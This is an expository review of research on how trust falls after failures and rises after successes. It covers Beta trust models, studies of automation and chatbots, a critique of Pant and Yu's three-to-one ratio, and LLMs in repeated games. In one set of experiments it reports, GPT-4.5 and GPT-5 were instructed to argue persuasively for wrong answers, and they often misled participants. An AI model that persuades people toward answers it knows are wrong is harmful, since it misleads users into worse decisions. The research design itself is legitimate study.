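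1. Predicted trust is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), the average of the distribution.
2. After a success, *α* grows by a fixed amount, the success weight.
3. After a failure, *β* grows by a different fixed amount, the failure weight.

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. Suppose a person starts with *α* = 60 and *β* = 40, so their trust is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60. A success raises it to 80 ÷ 120, or about 0.67, while a failure instead lowers it to 60 ÷ 150 = 0.40. The fall of 0.20 is three times the rise of 0.067, although the failure weight is only 2.5 times the success weight.

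If the same person had ten times as much experience, with *α* = 600 and *β* = 400, trust would still be 0.60, but a success would raise it by only 0.008 and a failure would lower it by 0.029. The model is a version of the learning-rate rule in which both rates shrink as experience accumulates. A success moves trust a fraction of the way to 1, and that fraction is the success weight divided by the new total of *α* and *β*. A failure moves trust towards 0 in the same way, using the failure weight. Because the rates shrink, the model can reproduce how most people's ratings settle down after many trials.

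If a machine succeeds with probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*r* × success weight ÷ (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight).

Trust in a machine that works 80% of the time settles at 0.80 if successes and failures have equal weight, but at about 0.62 if successes have a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50. In the second case, the person keeps trusting the machine less than its record justifies. The long-run level of trust can therefore reveal a bias that can't be detected from the sizes of single falls and rises.

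The formula, applied to the final ratings in the picture experiment, gives failures 1.4 to 2.0 times the weight of successes, well below three times. This estimate assumes that a rating of 74 means an expected success rate of 74% and that 40 trials were enough for trust to settle, but both assumptions are uncertain.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who rated their trust in four simulated surveillance drones over 100 trials. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's and 0.139 for another model. The fitted weights were generally larger for failures than for successes.

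Even when the model predicts well, its weights may reflect more than learning. In a Beta distribution, *α* and *β* determine both the average and how widely values spread around it. The more erratic a person's ratings are, the smaller *α* and *β* must be to fit them. The absolute size of a fitted weight is therefore hard to interpret without the starting values of *α* and *β*.

### How much people differ

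Some of Guo and Yang's participants didn't follow the usual pattern. Four, whom Guo and Yang called disbelievers, reported very low trust almost throughout. Others, whom they called oscillators, gave ratings that swung too widely for the model to predict. They called everyone else Bayesian decision makers. That name is loose, because nobody checked whether these people followed Bayes' rule. People belong to this group if the model predicts their ratings well and their trust isn't very low.

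Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same groups among 130 people who worked with a less reliable threat detector, which was right in 62% to 70% of trials. The table gives the average fitted weights. Starting trust and the final column are approximate because they are calculated from the average fitted values.

| Group | People | Starting trust | Success weight | Failure weight | Fall ÷ rise at the start |
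|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.64 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 1.5 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 3.2 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Everyone | 130 | 0.53 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 1.8 |

On average, the largest group gave slightly more weight to successes than to failures. Their trust still fell further after a failure than it rose after a success, because it started above the midpoint. The disbelievers gave failures about 15 times the weight of successes. They made up less than a fifth of the sample but contributed nearly half of the total failure weight, and without them the average failure weight would be smaller than the average success weight. Using the overall weights for everybody would therefore misdescribe both groups.

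The oscillators' weights mean little because the model fits their ratings badly. Its typical error was 0.24 for them and 0.06 for the largest group.

The low reliability may explain why most people in this experiment gave failures no extra weight. For someone trying to tell a 70% detector from a 62% one, a failure shifts the log-odds only about twice as much as a success, compared with 4.4 times as much for the 90% and 70% aids in the picture experiment. The two experiments also used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

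Distrust hurt participants' overall performance. They had to steer a drifting circle towards a target while deciding whether to open another screen and look for threats themselves. The disbelievers checked the other screen in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the largest group. This extra checking didn't significantly improve their detection of threats, and their total score was about 11% lower.

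Predicting who will become a disbeliever is harder. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) followed 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. The disbelievers in this study, like those in Chung and Yang's, expected less of automation from the start. Other differences were less consistent. For example, agreeableness varied between the groups in the smaller study but not in the larger one.

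Chung and Yang also built a decision tree that predicted a person's group from seven traits with 70% accuracy. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would be equally accurate, because 91 of the 130 participants were in that group. The tree may still be useful, because it could identify some of the disbelievers and oscillators, which a constant guess never would.

### Confident errors by AI systems

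AI systems often report how confident they are, and they can also lose trust when that confidence is misplaced. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, simulated a question-answering system and showed people 60 of its answers, each with a confidence score. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned whether the answer was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had high confidence scores. Otherwise, high confidence usually meant a correct answer.

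After those five errors, participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw them. Their bets stayed lower for the rest of the session. Correct answers with low confidence lowered bets less.

More errors didn't always reduce the bets further. Compared with each person's earlier bets, the estimated drop was 0.5 cents after one confident error (not statistically significant), 0.8 after three, 1.4 after five and 0.9 after nine. Subtracting a fixed amount for each error would not fit this pattern, just as it would not fit the effect of complaints on eBay.

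Low bets show that people doubted their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which is reasonable once confidence scores have misled them. This isn't quite the same as distrusting the answers, since a participant who is certain that the system is wrong should also bet 10 cents. The experiment also has no good event to compare with a confident error, so it gives no asymmetry ratio.

Jones and colleagues used real chatbots. In their first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, GPT-4.5 argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

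When the assistant disagreed with them, students followed the always-right assistant 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. For the always-wrong assistant, the figure fell from 56% to 35%. These results do not establish whether trust changes more after failure or after success, because the answer depends on the measure. In percentage points, the fall was 1.4 times the rise (21 against 15), although a rise from 80% cannot exceed 20 points. In odds, the rise was larger, because the odds of following the always-right assistant grew almost fivefold while those of following the always-wrong one fell by a factor of 2.4. The estimates are also uncertain because only about half of the conversations involved disagreement.

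After four wrong answers in a row, the assistant still persuaded 61% of students on the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about. In a second experiment, students received no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference. It persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. A third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and ended with a question they had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, 67% of students gave up the right answer if the assistant's record was good and 21% did if its record was bad. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

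A model that lowers trust after every error assumes that users notice the errors. In the standard design, participants always notice because the experimenter tells them about each error. People who ask a chatbot for career or medical advice may not learn for months, if ever, that the advice was wrong.

Even users who know that a machine makes errors often keep their trust in it. In a survey about LLM hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), 49% of participants said their experiences had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some of the last group hadn't known about hallucinations and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. Those who already expected errors had less reason to react. But the answers depend on people's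 memories of how their trust changed, and people who had given up on chatbots might have been less likely to take part.

### Human and machine partners in the same task

Comparing how people react to humans and machines requires keeping everything else the same. In *Individual differences in dynamic belief updating during trust learning*, Guigon, Topel and Charpentier had 334 people play a trust game for 60 rounds with human partners and 60 with machines, all of which followed preset strategies. Participants changed the amount they sent more after losses than after gains. This difference was greater with human partners, as betrayal aversion would predict. It also shrank as partners repeatedly switched between trustworthy and untrustworthy behaviour, so people's reaction to losses may depend on how used they are to losing.

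A model with separate learning rates for gains and losses, and for humans and machines, fitted best overall. About 73% of participants followed it, while the rest seemed to use simple rules, such as copying the partner's last move. Part of the asymmetry in the amounts sent may be a ceiling effect, because many people sent close to the maximum when a partner was generous.

Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, found almost no difference between human and machine partners. In each round, participants divided 40 points between themselves and three partners, whom they believed to be either people or computers. All the partners were actually the same programs, which returned three times what they received for 70 rounds and then only as much as they received. People reduced their investments slightly faster when they thought the partners were human, but the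 effect was so small that Collins and Juvina doubt it is real. The analysis included only 33 people after exclusions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment seems to contradict both studies, because a partner's record mattered more when the partner was a machine. GPT-5 and human advisers were both told to argue for an assigned answer. GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time after four correct answers, compared with 55% after two correct and two incorrect ones. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

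The tasks probably explain the conflict. In the trust games, partners differed only in what participants believed about them, and a loss meant that the partner had kept the money. But in the advice experiment, the human advisers wrote messages about a quarter as long as GPT-5's and often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. A good record may help only an adviser who can also give a convincing explanation. In addition, 53% of the participants who had a human adviser thought it was an AI. The experiment provides a useful practical comparison of real chatbots with real amateurs, but it can't isolate how people react to a partner they believe to be a machine.

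### Why machines might be different

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so failures disappoint them more. Jones and colleagues' results partly support this. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people who had disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots mostly starts high and is lost rather than gained. But another comparison in the same experiment, which matched how often the adviser was right, suggests that a perfect record still increased trust in GPT-5, raising its success rate from 74% to 90%.

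Expectations of perfection also can't explain how the disbelievers reacted to failures. Chung and Yang asked participants how far they expected automation to be almost perfectly reliable, and the largest group averaged only 1.9 out of 5. The disbelievers scored lowest, yet they gave failures by far the most weight relative to successes. Perhaps low expectations lead people to dismiss successes as luck, much as people who distrusted nuclear power found bad news about it more informative.

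People might also read a machine's failure as a lack of ability rather than bad intent. One stupid act does little to change the view that a person is clever, so this reading should make the asymmetry smaller for machines than for people. The results of the trust games fit that prediction, but people don't always read machine errors this way. After GPT-4.5 had argued for four wrong answers, students rated it about as likely to have instructions to mislead them (5.9 out of 7) as to be mistaken (5.7). It did have such instructions, and it could have answered correctly without them. However, the students had not been told that their adviser was a chatbot, so some may have thought they were judging a person.

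Failures on easy tasks might damage trust more because they suggest that a machine lacks a basic skill. The picture experiment provides only weak evidence for this. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people first chose correctly but ended up wrong after bad advice, and by 4.2 when both the person and the aid were wrong from the start, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). When people chose correctly and ignored the bad advice, trust fell by only 3.7, although the picture was just as easy to recognise, so being misled seems to have mattered more than how easy the task was.

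Finally, an error could reduce trust beyond the task or system where it occurred. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and maths questions and made the system confidently wrong about only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by more than half as much, 0.53 cents, on the other. Participants believed that a single system answered both kinds, and someone who finds its confidence scores misleading in maths has good reason to doubt them in trivia.

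People may respond differently when the machines are separate, as Roberts, Levine and Risen's games with algorithms suggested. In Collins and Juvina's game, all three partners became less generous at the same time, but one was available in every round and the others only every third or sixth round on average. Participants quickly sent less to the first partner and briefly sent slightly more to the other two, before they had much chance to see that those had also become less generous. Disappointment with one partner apparently made people try the others instead of giving up on all three.

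## Computer models that build the asymmetry in, and where their numbers come from

Measured ratios vary widely, but a modeller still has to choose one. Pant and Yu chose three to one for a family of models in which organisations or software agents decide how far to trust each other. They describe the figure as empirically validated, but their evidence supports it much less than that suggests.

### Earlier models

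In 1994, the computer scientist Stephen Marsh proposed that a program could store its trust in another party as a number and check that number before deciding whether to cooperate. In 1999, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur described several ways a designer could make such a number change with experience. A program with "slow positive, fast negative" dynamics needs many good experiences to gain trust but only a few bad ones to lose it. Other programs do the reverse, or gain and lose trust at the same pace. Jonker and Treur did not give a ratio for "many" to "a few", so a designer who chose the slow-positive, fast-negative type had to find one elsewhere.

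Beta reputation systems, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail introduced in 2002, avoid the choice by counting good and bad reports equally. In the simplest version,

trust = (good reports + 1) ÷ (good reports + bad reports + 2).

A seller with nine good reports and one bad one has a score of 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. Another good report would raise the score to 11 ÷ 13, or 0.85. Another bad one would lower it to 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77, a change five times as large before rounding.

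Pant and Yu object that standard Bayesian systems of this kind give good and bad evidence equal and opposite effects, and so miss the asymmetry seen in people. These systems do weight good and bad reports equally, but a bad report still lowers a well-trusted seller's score more than a good report raises it, as it would under the learning-rate rule with equal rates. A symmetric system can't reproduce a person who ends up trusting partners less than their records justify. Modelling that requires unequal weights, as in Guo and Yang's version of the Beta model.

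### Pant and Yu's equations

Pant and Yu designed their model for requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a new system has to do, which often involves organisations that are also competitors. The model compares what a partner does with a baseline, the level of cooperation that a contract or past conduct leads the trustor to expect. It turns the difference into a signal *s*:

*s* = tanh(*κ* × (partner's action − baseline)).

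The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is an S-shaped function that keeps the signal between −1 and 1, however extreme the action. If *s* is positive, trust rises by

*λ₊* × *s* × (1 − *T*) × (1 − *R*).

If *s* is negative, trust falls by

*λ₋* × |*s*| × *T* × (1 + *ξ* × *D*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Trust in the partner, from 0 to 1 | about 0.5 for a new partner |
| *κ* | Sensitivity of the signal to the partner's action | 1.0 |
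| *λ₊* | Learning rate for good acts | 0.10 |
| *λ₋* | Learning rate for bad acts | 0.30 |
| *R* | Reputation damage, a stored record of the partner's violations, from 0 to 1 | 0 for a clean record |
| *D* | How much the trustor depends on the partner, from 0 to 1 | varies |
| *ξ* | How strongly dependence increases the harm of a violation | 0.50 |

Each violation also adds 0.60 × |*s*| × (1 − *R*) to the reputation damage, and 3% of the existing damage fades each period. This is the learning-rate rule, except that past violations slow the growth of trust and dependence makes trust fall further.

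Suppose a company expects its partner to send two engineers to a joint project each month. The company's trust in the partner and its dependence on the partner are both 0.60, and the partner has no reputation damage. If three engineers come, the signal is tanh(1), or 0.76, and trust rises by 0.1 × 0.76 × 0.4, to 0.63. If only one comes, the signal is −0.76, trust falls by 0.3 × 0.76 × 0.6 × 1.3, to 0.42, and reputation damage rises to 0.46. If the partner then sends three engineers the next month, trust rises by only 0.024, about half of what it would have gained without the damage. The partner has to send three engineers for about eight months in a row before trust is back at 0.60.

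The tanh function also makes several small failures reduce trust more than one big failure of the same total size. Suppose trust is 0.80 and the company doesn't depend on the partner. If the partner falls three units short once, trust drops to 0.56. If it falls one unit short three times in a row, trust drops to 0.37. Pant and Yu regard this as realistic, but the records of eBay sellers suggest that the first complaint did most of the damage.

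The term 1 − *R*, which Pant and Yu call a trust ceiling, only slows recovery in their equation, although they write that it prevents full recovery. As long as *R* is below 1, every good act closes part of the gap between current trust and full trust, and the damage itself fades. After a severe violation and 35 periods of cooperation, trust in their median simulation stood at 111% of its level before the violation. *Trust Dynamics*, the documentation for their software, argues that the relationship is still worse off, because trust would have grown further without the violation.

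The documentation gives a different equation for good acts, in which trust changes by *λ₊* × *s* × (1 − *R* − *T*). Trust now moves towards 1 − *R* instead of 1, so there is a real ceiling, although it rises as the damage fades. Oddly, this means that good behaviour can lower trust for a while after a serious violation. Suppose trust is 0.90 when a partner with a clean record commits the worst possible violation. With no dependence, trust falls to 0.63, while reputation damage jumps to 0.60 and lowers the ceiling to 0.40. If the partner then cooperates fully, trust falls again, to 0.61.

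### Where three to one comes from

Pant and Yu say that trust erodes about three times as fast as it builds, and they cite Slovic's questionnaire about a nuclear power plant. Slovic did not measure such a rate, and the average ratings for bad and good news in that study differ by a factor of only about 1.5. Pant and Yu also cite Rozin and Royzman, who reviewed negativity bias in general and give no ratio for trust.

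For their second argument, they ran the model with 78,125 combinations of settings, using five values for each of seven parameters. They report a median "negativity ratio" of 3.0 and a mean of 3.47, and conclude that asymmetric updating is inherent in the model's structure and doesn't depend on the particular settings.

But they define the negativity ratio as *λ₋* ÷ *λ₊* and chose both rates themselves. They took *λ₊* from between 0.05 and 0.15 and *λ₋* from between 0.15 and 0.45, so every value in the second range is three times the corresponding value in the first. The table shows each rate for bad acts divided by each rate for good acts.

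| *λ₋* | *λ₊* = 0.05 | *λ₊* = 0.075 | *λ₊* = 0.10 | *λ₊* = 0.125 | *λ₊* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.225 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.375 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.75 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The median of these 25 numbers is 3 and the mean is 3.48. The lowest is 1 and the highest is 9, as in the paper. The other five parameters don't enter the ratio, so the result doesn't require simulating trust, and running the model 78,125 times only repeats each division 3,125 times. If Pant and Yu had used a range of 0.05 to 0.15 for both rates, the median would have been 1.

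The mean of the ratios is higher than the median because dividing by small numbers produces a few large ratios. Pant and Yu interpret the difference as agreeing with the evidence that people give bad events more weight. But if both rates had the same range, the median would be 1 and the mean would still be 1.16. The ratio of the good rate to the bad rate would then have the same mean, which by their reasoning would show a positivity bias. They also state that about 68% of the ratios lie within 1 of the median, but in the table only 13 of 25 (52%) do.

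Pant and Yu later searched the combinations for those that best met several goals at once, one of which was a ratio as close as possible to 3. The top combinations had a ratio of exactly 3.000, which makes the number look even more exact.

Another headline figure has the same origin. Pant and Yu report that trust erodes 27% faster when the trustor depends heavily on the partner (*D* = 0.8) than when it depends little (*D* = 0.2). With the typical *ξ* of 0.50, the equation gives 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or 1.27. The experiment used no data about people or organisations, so it can't show how they behave. It is still a useful check of the software, because trust stayed between 0 and 1 and responded in the intended direction across a wide range of settings.

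### The Renault–Nissan case

Pant and Yu compared the model with a real relationship, the alliance between Renault and Nissan. In 1999, the French carmaker Renault paid $5.4 billion for 36.8% of Nissan, which was close to bankruptcy, and sent Carlos Ghosn to rescue it. Nissan returned to profit, and the companies shared platforms and purchasing for almost two decades. In November 2018, Japanese authorities arrested Ghosn for alleged financial misconduct. Many observers thought Nissan executives had arranged the arrest to prevent a closer union with Renault. Cooperation collapsed, and in 2023 the partners agreed to cut Renault's stake from 43% to 15%.

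Nobody measured how much the two companies trusted each other, so Pant and Yu worked from histories and press reports. They divided the alliance into five phases and estimated how far cooperation was above or below the baseline in each. They also rated each parameter on a seven-point scale and converted the ratings to numbers, which gave the usual learning rates of 0.10 and 0.30. In the simulation, trust rises from 0.5 to above 0.95, drops to 0.15 during the four quarters of the crisis, and recovers to 0.45 by 2025.

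They then scored the result on a 60-point scale and gave it 49 points, or 81.7%:

- Trust state alignment, 10 out of 15: trust follows a plausible path.
- Behavioural prediction, 15 out of 15: trust rises in cooperative phases and falls in the crisis.
- Mechanism validation, 15 out of 15: trust falls at least 1.5 times as fast as it builds, fails to recover to 90% of its earlier level, and leaves lasting reputation damage.
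- Outcome correspondence, 9 out of 15: the final level is reasonable and the changes between phases are visible.

The simulation fits the history well overall, and correctly shows no recovery of trust within a year of Ghosn's arrest. But its full score for behavioural prediction was nearly guaranteed, because the equations always raise trust when cooperation is above the baseline and lower it when cooperation is below.

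The score also provides very little information about the ratio. The table shows the results of the published equations for the crisis and recovery, using three different rates for bad acts and leaving everything else unchanged. The top row is close to the published values of 0.15 and 0.45.

| Rate for bad acts ÷ rate for good acts | Trust after the crisis | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
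| 2 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Even with equal learning rates, trust moves in the right direction in every phase and ends well below its earlier level, within the range of 0.2 to 0.8 that Pant and Yu count as reasonable. It also falls more than three times as fast per quarter during the crisis as it rose in the first phase, because the crisis involved extreme conduct and began when trust was near its maximum. A model with equal rates would fail the speed test only if that test compared the learning rates themselves, and it would then lose 5 of 60 points.

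Descriptions such as "deep mistrust" can't settle whether trust was 0.14 or 0.30. The rates Pant and Yu chose for the alliance are the middle values of the two ranges in the computer experiment, so their ratio matches the experiment's median. Pant and Yu count this match as independent support for their model, but it comes from making the same choice twice. Elsewhere they describe the crisis as a "6:1 asymmetry", since trust collapsed in 4 quarters and had only partly recovered after about 25. That ratio compares the time trust took to fall with the time it took to recover, so it depends on how bad the violation was as well as on the weight of bad events.

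*Trust Dynamics* describes a second simulation of the alliance, with learning rates of 0.08 and 0.32, a ratio of four to one. It runs in years instead of quarters, starts with trust at 0.30, and divides the history differently, treating 1999 to 2001 as a crisis. It is also scored differently, with 12 points for each of the five phases, but the total is again 49 out of 60. Since ratios of three to one and four to one got the same score under different rules, the score can't be evidence for either ratio.

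Pant and Yu acknowledge many of these limits. They write that 81.7% isn't a measure of predictive accuracy, that a single alliance can't show whether the model holds in general, and that other researchers might rate the same evidence differently. They fitted the model to past events and suggest a stricter test, which would set the parameters from the years up to 2010 and then predict the rest. They also suggest varying *λ₊* between 0.08 and 0.12 and *λ₋* between 0.25 and 0.35, which allows ratios of *λ₋* to *λ₊* from about 2.1 to 4.4, to see whether the results change.

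They also mention limits in the model's psychology. Every actor updates trust by the same rule and sees the partner's actions perfectly, and a single score covers trust in both ability and intentions. They think this last simplification matters for Renault and Nissan, because each company doubted the other's motives but still respected its engineering.

### What the setting does to trust

As under the simple learning-rate rule, rates of three to one produce an asymmetry ratio of three only when trust is 0.5. The ratio is 3 × *T* ÷ (1 − *T*) if the partner has a clean record, the trustor doesn't depend on the partner, and the two signals are equally strong. The table uses the strongest possible signals.

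| Trust before the event | Rise after a good act | Fall after a bad act | Asymmetry ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Reputation damage and dependence raise the ratio. With trust at 0.5, dependence at 0.8 and reputation damage at 0.6, the ratio is 3 × 1.4 ÷ 0.4, or 10.5.

No experiment in earlier sections found a ratio close to 27. In the picture-memory test with an automated aid, people whose average trust was around 0.7 to 0.8 lost about three times as much trust after a failure as they gained after a success. At trust of 0.74, the model gives a ratio of 8.5. These equations produce the observed ratio only if the learning rates are nearly equal. A modeller who enters a measured ratio of three as the ratio of learning rates therefore counts part of the asymmetry twice, because the equations already make high trust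 fall further than it rises.

The model implies that deeply distrustful people respond more to good acts than to bad ones, unlike the disbelievers in Chung and Yang's experiment.

Over many interactions, the ratio determines how much trust an imperfect partner can earn. Suppose a partner cooperates 90% of the time, or nine times for each bad act, and its good and bad acts both send the strongest signals. Without reputation damage, average trust settles at 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 0.75, by the formula from the discussion of couples. If trust rose and fell at equal rates, it would settle at 0.90, the partner's actual rate of cooperation. For a partner that cooperates half the time, the figures are 0.25 and 0.50.

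Reputation damage lowers trust much further. A partner that commits a full violation in one period out of ten adds damage faster than it fades, and *R* averages 0.67 in the long run. The table shows the average trust in such a partner, assuming no dependence. The figures for the paper's equation are approximate.

| Version of the model | Equal rates (0.10 and 0.10) | Three to one (0.10 and 0.30) |
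|---|---|---|
| No reputation damage | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| With reputation damage, equation in the 2025 paper | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| With reputation damage, equation in the documentation | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The documentation classifies trust of 0.25 as "low", which calls for cautious engagement, even though the partner keeps nine out of ten commitments. The ratio between the learning rates hardly matters in that version, since equal rates give nearly the same result. A user who wants to know why agents in a simulation distrust each other should check the reputation settings before the learning rates.

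Pant and Yu argue that the asymmetry also protects agents from partners who build up trust in order to exploit it. Most of that protection comes from the model's memory of past violations, recorded as reputation damage, and only a little from the larger drop in trust after each one. Suppose a partner repeatedly cooperates fully for ten rounds and then cheats once. Without reputation damage, trust just before each cheat is 0.86 with three-to-one rates and 0.95 with equal rates. With reputation damage, calculated using the equation in the 2025 paper, it is only 0.52.

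In the 2025 model, trust affects how strongly agents respond to their partners' behaviour. An agent benefits more from cooperating when its partner exceeds the baseline and less when the partner falls short, and the model multiplies both effects by trust. If a partner falls two units short, at the typical setting for this effect, an agent with trust of 0.9 loses 0.36 for each unit of its own cooperation, while an agent with trust of 0.2 loses only 0.08. The distrustful agent therefore has less reason than the trusting one to cut back its cooperation in response to bad behaviour. If a high ratio lowers trust, it weakens punishment as well as reward.

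### How the figure spread

Later work by the same researchers treats the three-to-one ratio as settled. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, model reciprocity, in which partners answer cooperation with cooperation and withdraw it after a breach. They reuse the earlier trust model with its "3:1 negativity bias" and write that comprehensive validation in the earlier report had shown that ratios of about three to one agree with behavioural economics. The evidence they cite is that report's computer experiment, which fixed the ratio in advance.

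Pant and Yu tested the model in their reciprocity report across 15,625 combinations of settings and applied it to Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024, where it scored 43 out of 51 points (84.3%). These tests check reciprocity, such as whether agents reduce cooperation after a partner defects. They don't compare the three-to-one ratio with any other, so the results don't support the trust setting.

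In May 2026, the figure became a default in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, software that other researchers can download. It provides twenty simulated environments in which AI agents learn by trial and error to deal with partners who are also rivals. Its case studies cover four real relationships. The Renault–Nissan score is again 81.7%, and the App Store score is 87.3%, slightly higher than a month earlier. The score for a third case, a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, rose from 45 out of 60 in the 2025 trust paper to 58 in the April 2026 report. A model can improve between versions, but researchers who score their own models should also have somebody else score them.

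The evidence cited for the ratio has grown broader. *Coopetition-Gym v1* attributes the ratio to studies of trust in marriages, reputation in repeated games and consumers' reactions to product failures, with one reference for all three. Research in these areas doesn't support the ratio. The five-to-one figure for marriages comes from counting acts, the ratios of learning rates fitted to trust games range from about a tenth to about three, and the studies of product recalls had no comparable good event.

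Under the published rule, 25 steps of full cooperation raise trust from 0.20 to 0.94. One full defection then lowers it to 0.66, about the level it had reached after eight steps, and only five defections in a row bring it back below 0.20. A caption in the same document overstates this effect, describing a single defection that wipes out 25 steps of trust-building within five steps.

The ratio can influence which learning algorithms look good. *Coopetition-Gym v1* explains that an agent that occasionally defects is penalized for many steps afterwards, which helps its trust environments distinguish sharply between types of algorithm. An algorithm that keeps experimenting with its actions will sometimes fall below the baseline, and so will do worse at three to one than at equal rates.

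*Trust Dynamics* gives an example of how strong this effect might be. An agent that acted at random cooperated at an average level of 47.7% and finished with trust of 7.1%. An agent that always did the same thing averaged 55.0%, finished with trust of 98.7%, and earned almost three times as much. The documentation attributes these results to the second agent's consistency. That is probably part of the reason, but the second agent also cooperated more. If the baseline was below 55%, all its actions counted as good and trust could only rise, whatever the ratio. Separating the two explanations would require a random agent and a constant agent with the same average, tested at equal rates as well as at three to one. Users can run this test because the software lets them change both rates.

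In the 2025 paper, Pant and Yu also use the figure to recommend that software agents weight negative evidence about three times as heavily as positive evidence, "to achieve realistic trust dynamics". But there is no obvious reason for an agent that manages a supply chain to resemble a person, so even a perfectly measured human ratio wouldn't justify the recommendation.

### Other models, other reasons

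Kalluri's 2026 simulation of human-robot teams uses a smaller weight of 1.5 for bad events, which happens to equal the ratio of the average ratings in Slovic's data. Kalluri cites a meta-analysis, an unlikely source for such a number. The best-known meta-analysis of trust in robots, which Peter Hancock and colleagues published in 2011, pooled results on how strongly trust depends on factors such as a robot's performance. It can show that people trust better robots more, but it doesn't compare the fall in trust after one failure with the rise after one success.

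In the simulation's main result on asymmetry, the total trust lost over a run was 0.31 times the total gained. This cumulative ratio is compatible with a weight of 1.5 for single events. Total gains minus total losses equal the change in trust over the run, so the ratio is below 1 whenever trust ends higher than it began. For example, if trust starts at 0.30, gains 0.58 in all and loses 0.18, it ends at 0.70 and the ratio is 0.31. If every failure lowered trust by exactly 1.5 times as much as a success raised it, a ratio of 0.31 would mean about five successes for each failure. A robot that failed more often would produce a higher ratio with the same people and the same weight.

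MATE, another model of trust, gives bad evidence extra weight for security reasons. The right weight therefore depends on the attacks the system will face and the honest mistakes it has to tolerate, neither of which can be estimated from a questionnaire about a nuclear power plant.

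## Whether artificial agents update trust as people do, and whether they should

A designer who writes a trust equation chooses how heavily a failure counts, but nobody chooses this for a large language model. The model learns from human writing, so it might react to betrayal much as people do. Researchers have tested this by having language models play the games that economists use to study people.

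### GPT-4 after a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 8 points per round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other nothing. One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round.

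Distrust doesn't explain this behavior well, although it looks like an extreme negativity bias. GPT-4 scored 90 points by defecting in the last nine rounds, and would have earned 72 by forgiving the program straight away. When the researchers announced in advance that the program would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, although it had reason to expect cooperation in nine of them. But it did not exploit a program that always cooperated, so the first defection changed how it played.

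GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, but rarely when the options were relabelled or points were replaced with dollars. In the 2023 preprint of the study, GPT-4 given this information about mistakes started cooperating again in round 3, much as people are lenient in noisy games. Other models of that period were more lenient from the start. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do.

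### Older models in trust games and at slot machines

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, gave each model 53 invented personas and $10 to use in a trust game. They concluded that GPT-4 trusts much as people do. It sent $6.90 on average, close to the $6.00 that people sent in an earlier experiment. But when the other player could not return anything, people sent only $3.60, while GPT-4 still sent $6.30. The prospect of a return accounts for $2.40 of what people sent but only $0.60 of what GPT-4 sent, so most of GPT-4's apparent trust was closer to generosity.

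In repeated games between two GPT-4 agents, Xie and colleagues looked for three human patterns, such as a stable share of money returned, and found each in at least 14 of 16 pairs. None of these patterns shows how far trust falls after a betrayal. Xie and colleagues also found that telling models not to trust the other player changed most models' behaviour more easily than telling them to trust. This isn't asymmetric updating, because the models were following an instruction, not learning about a partner. Ceiling effects may also explain part of the difference.

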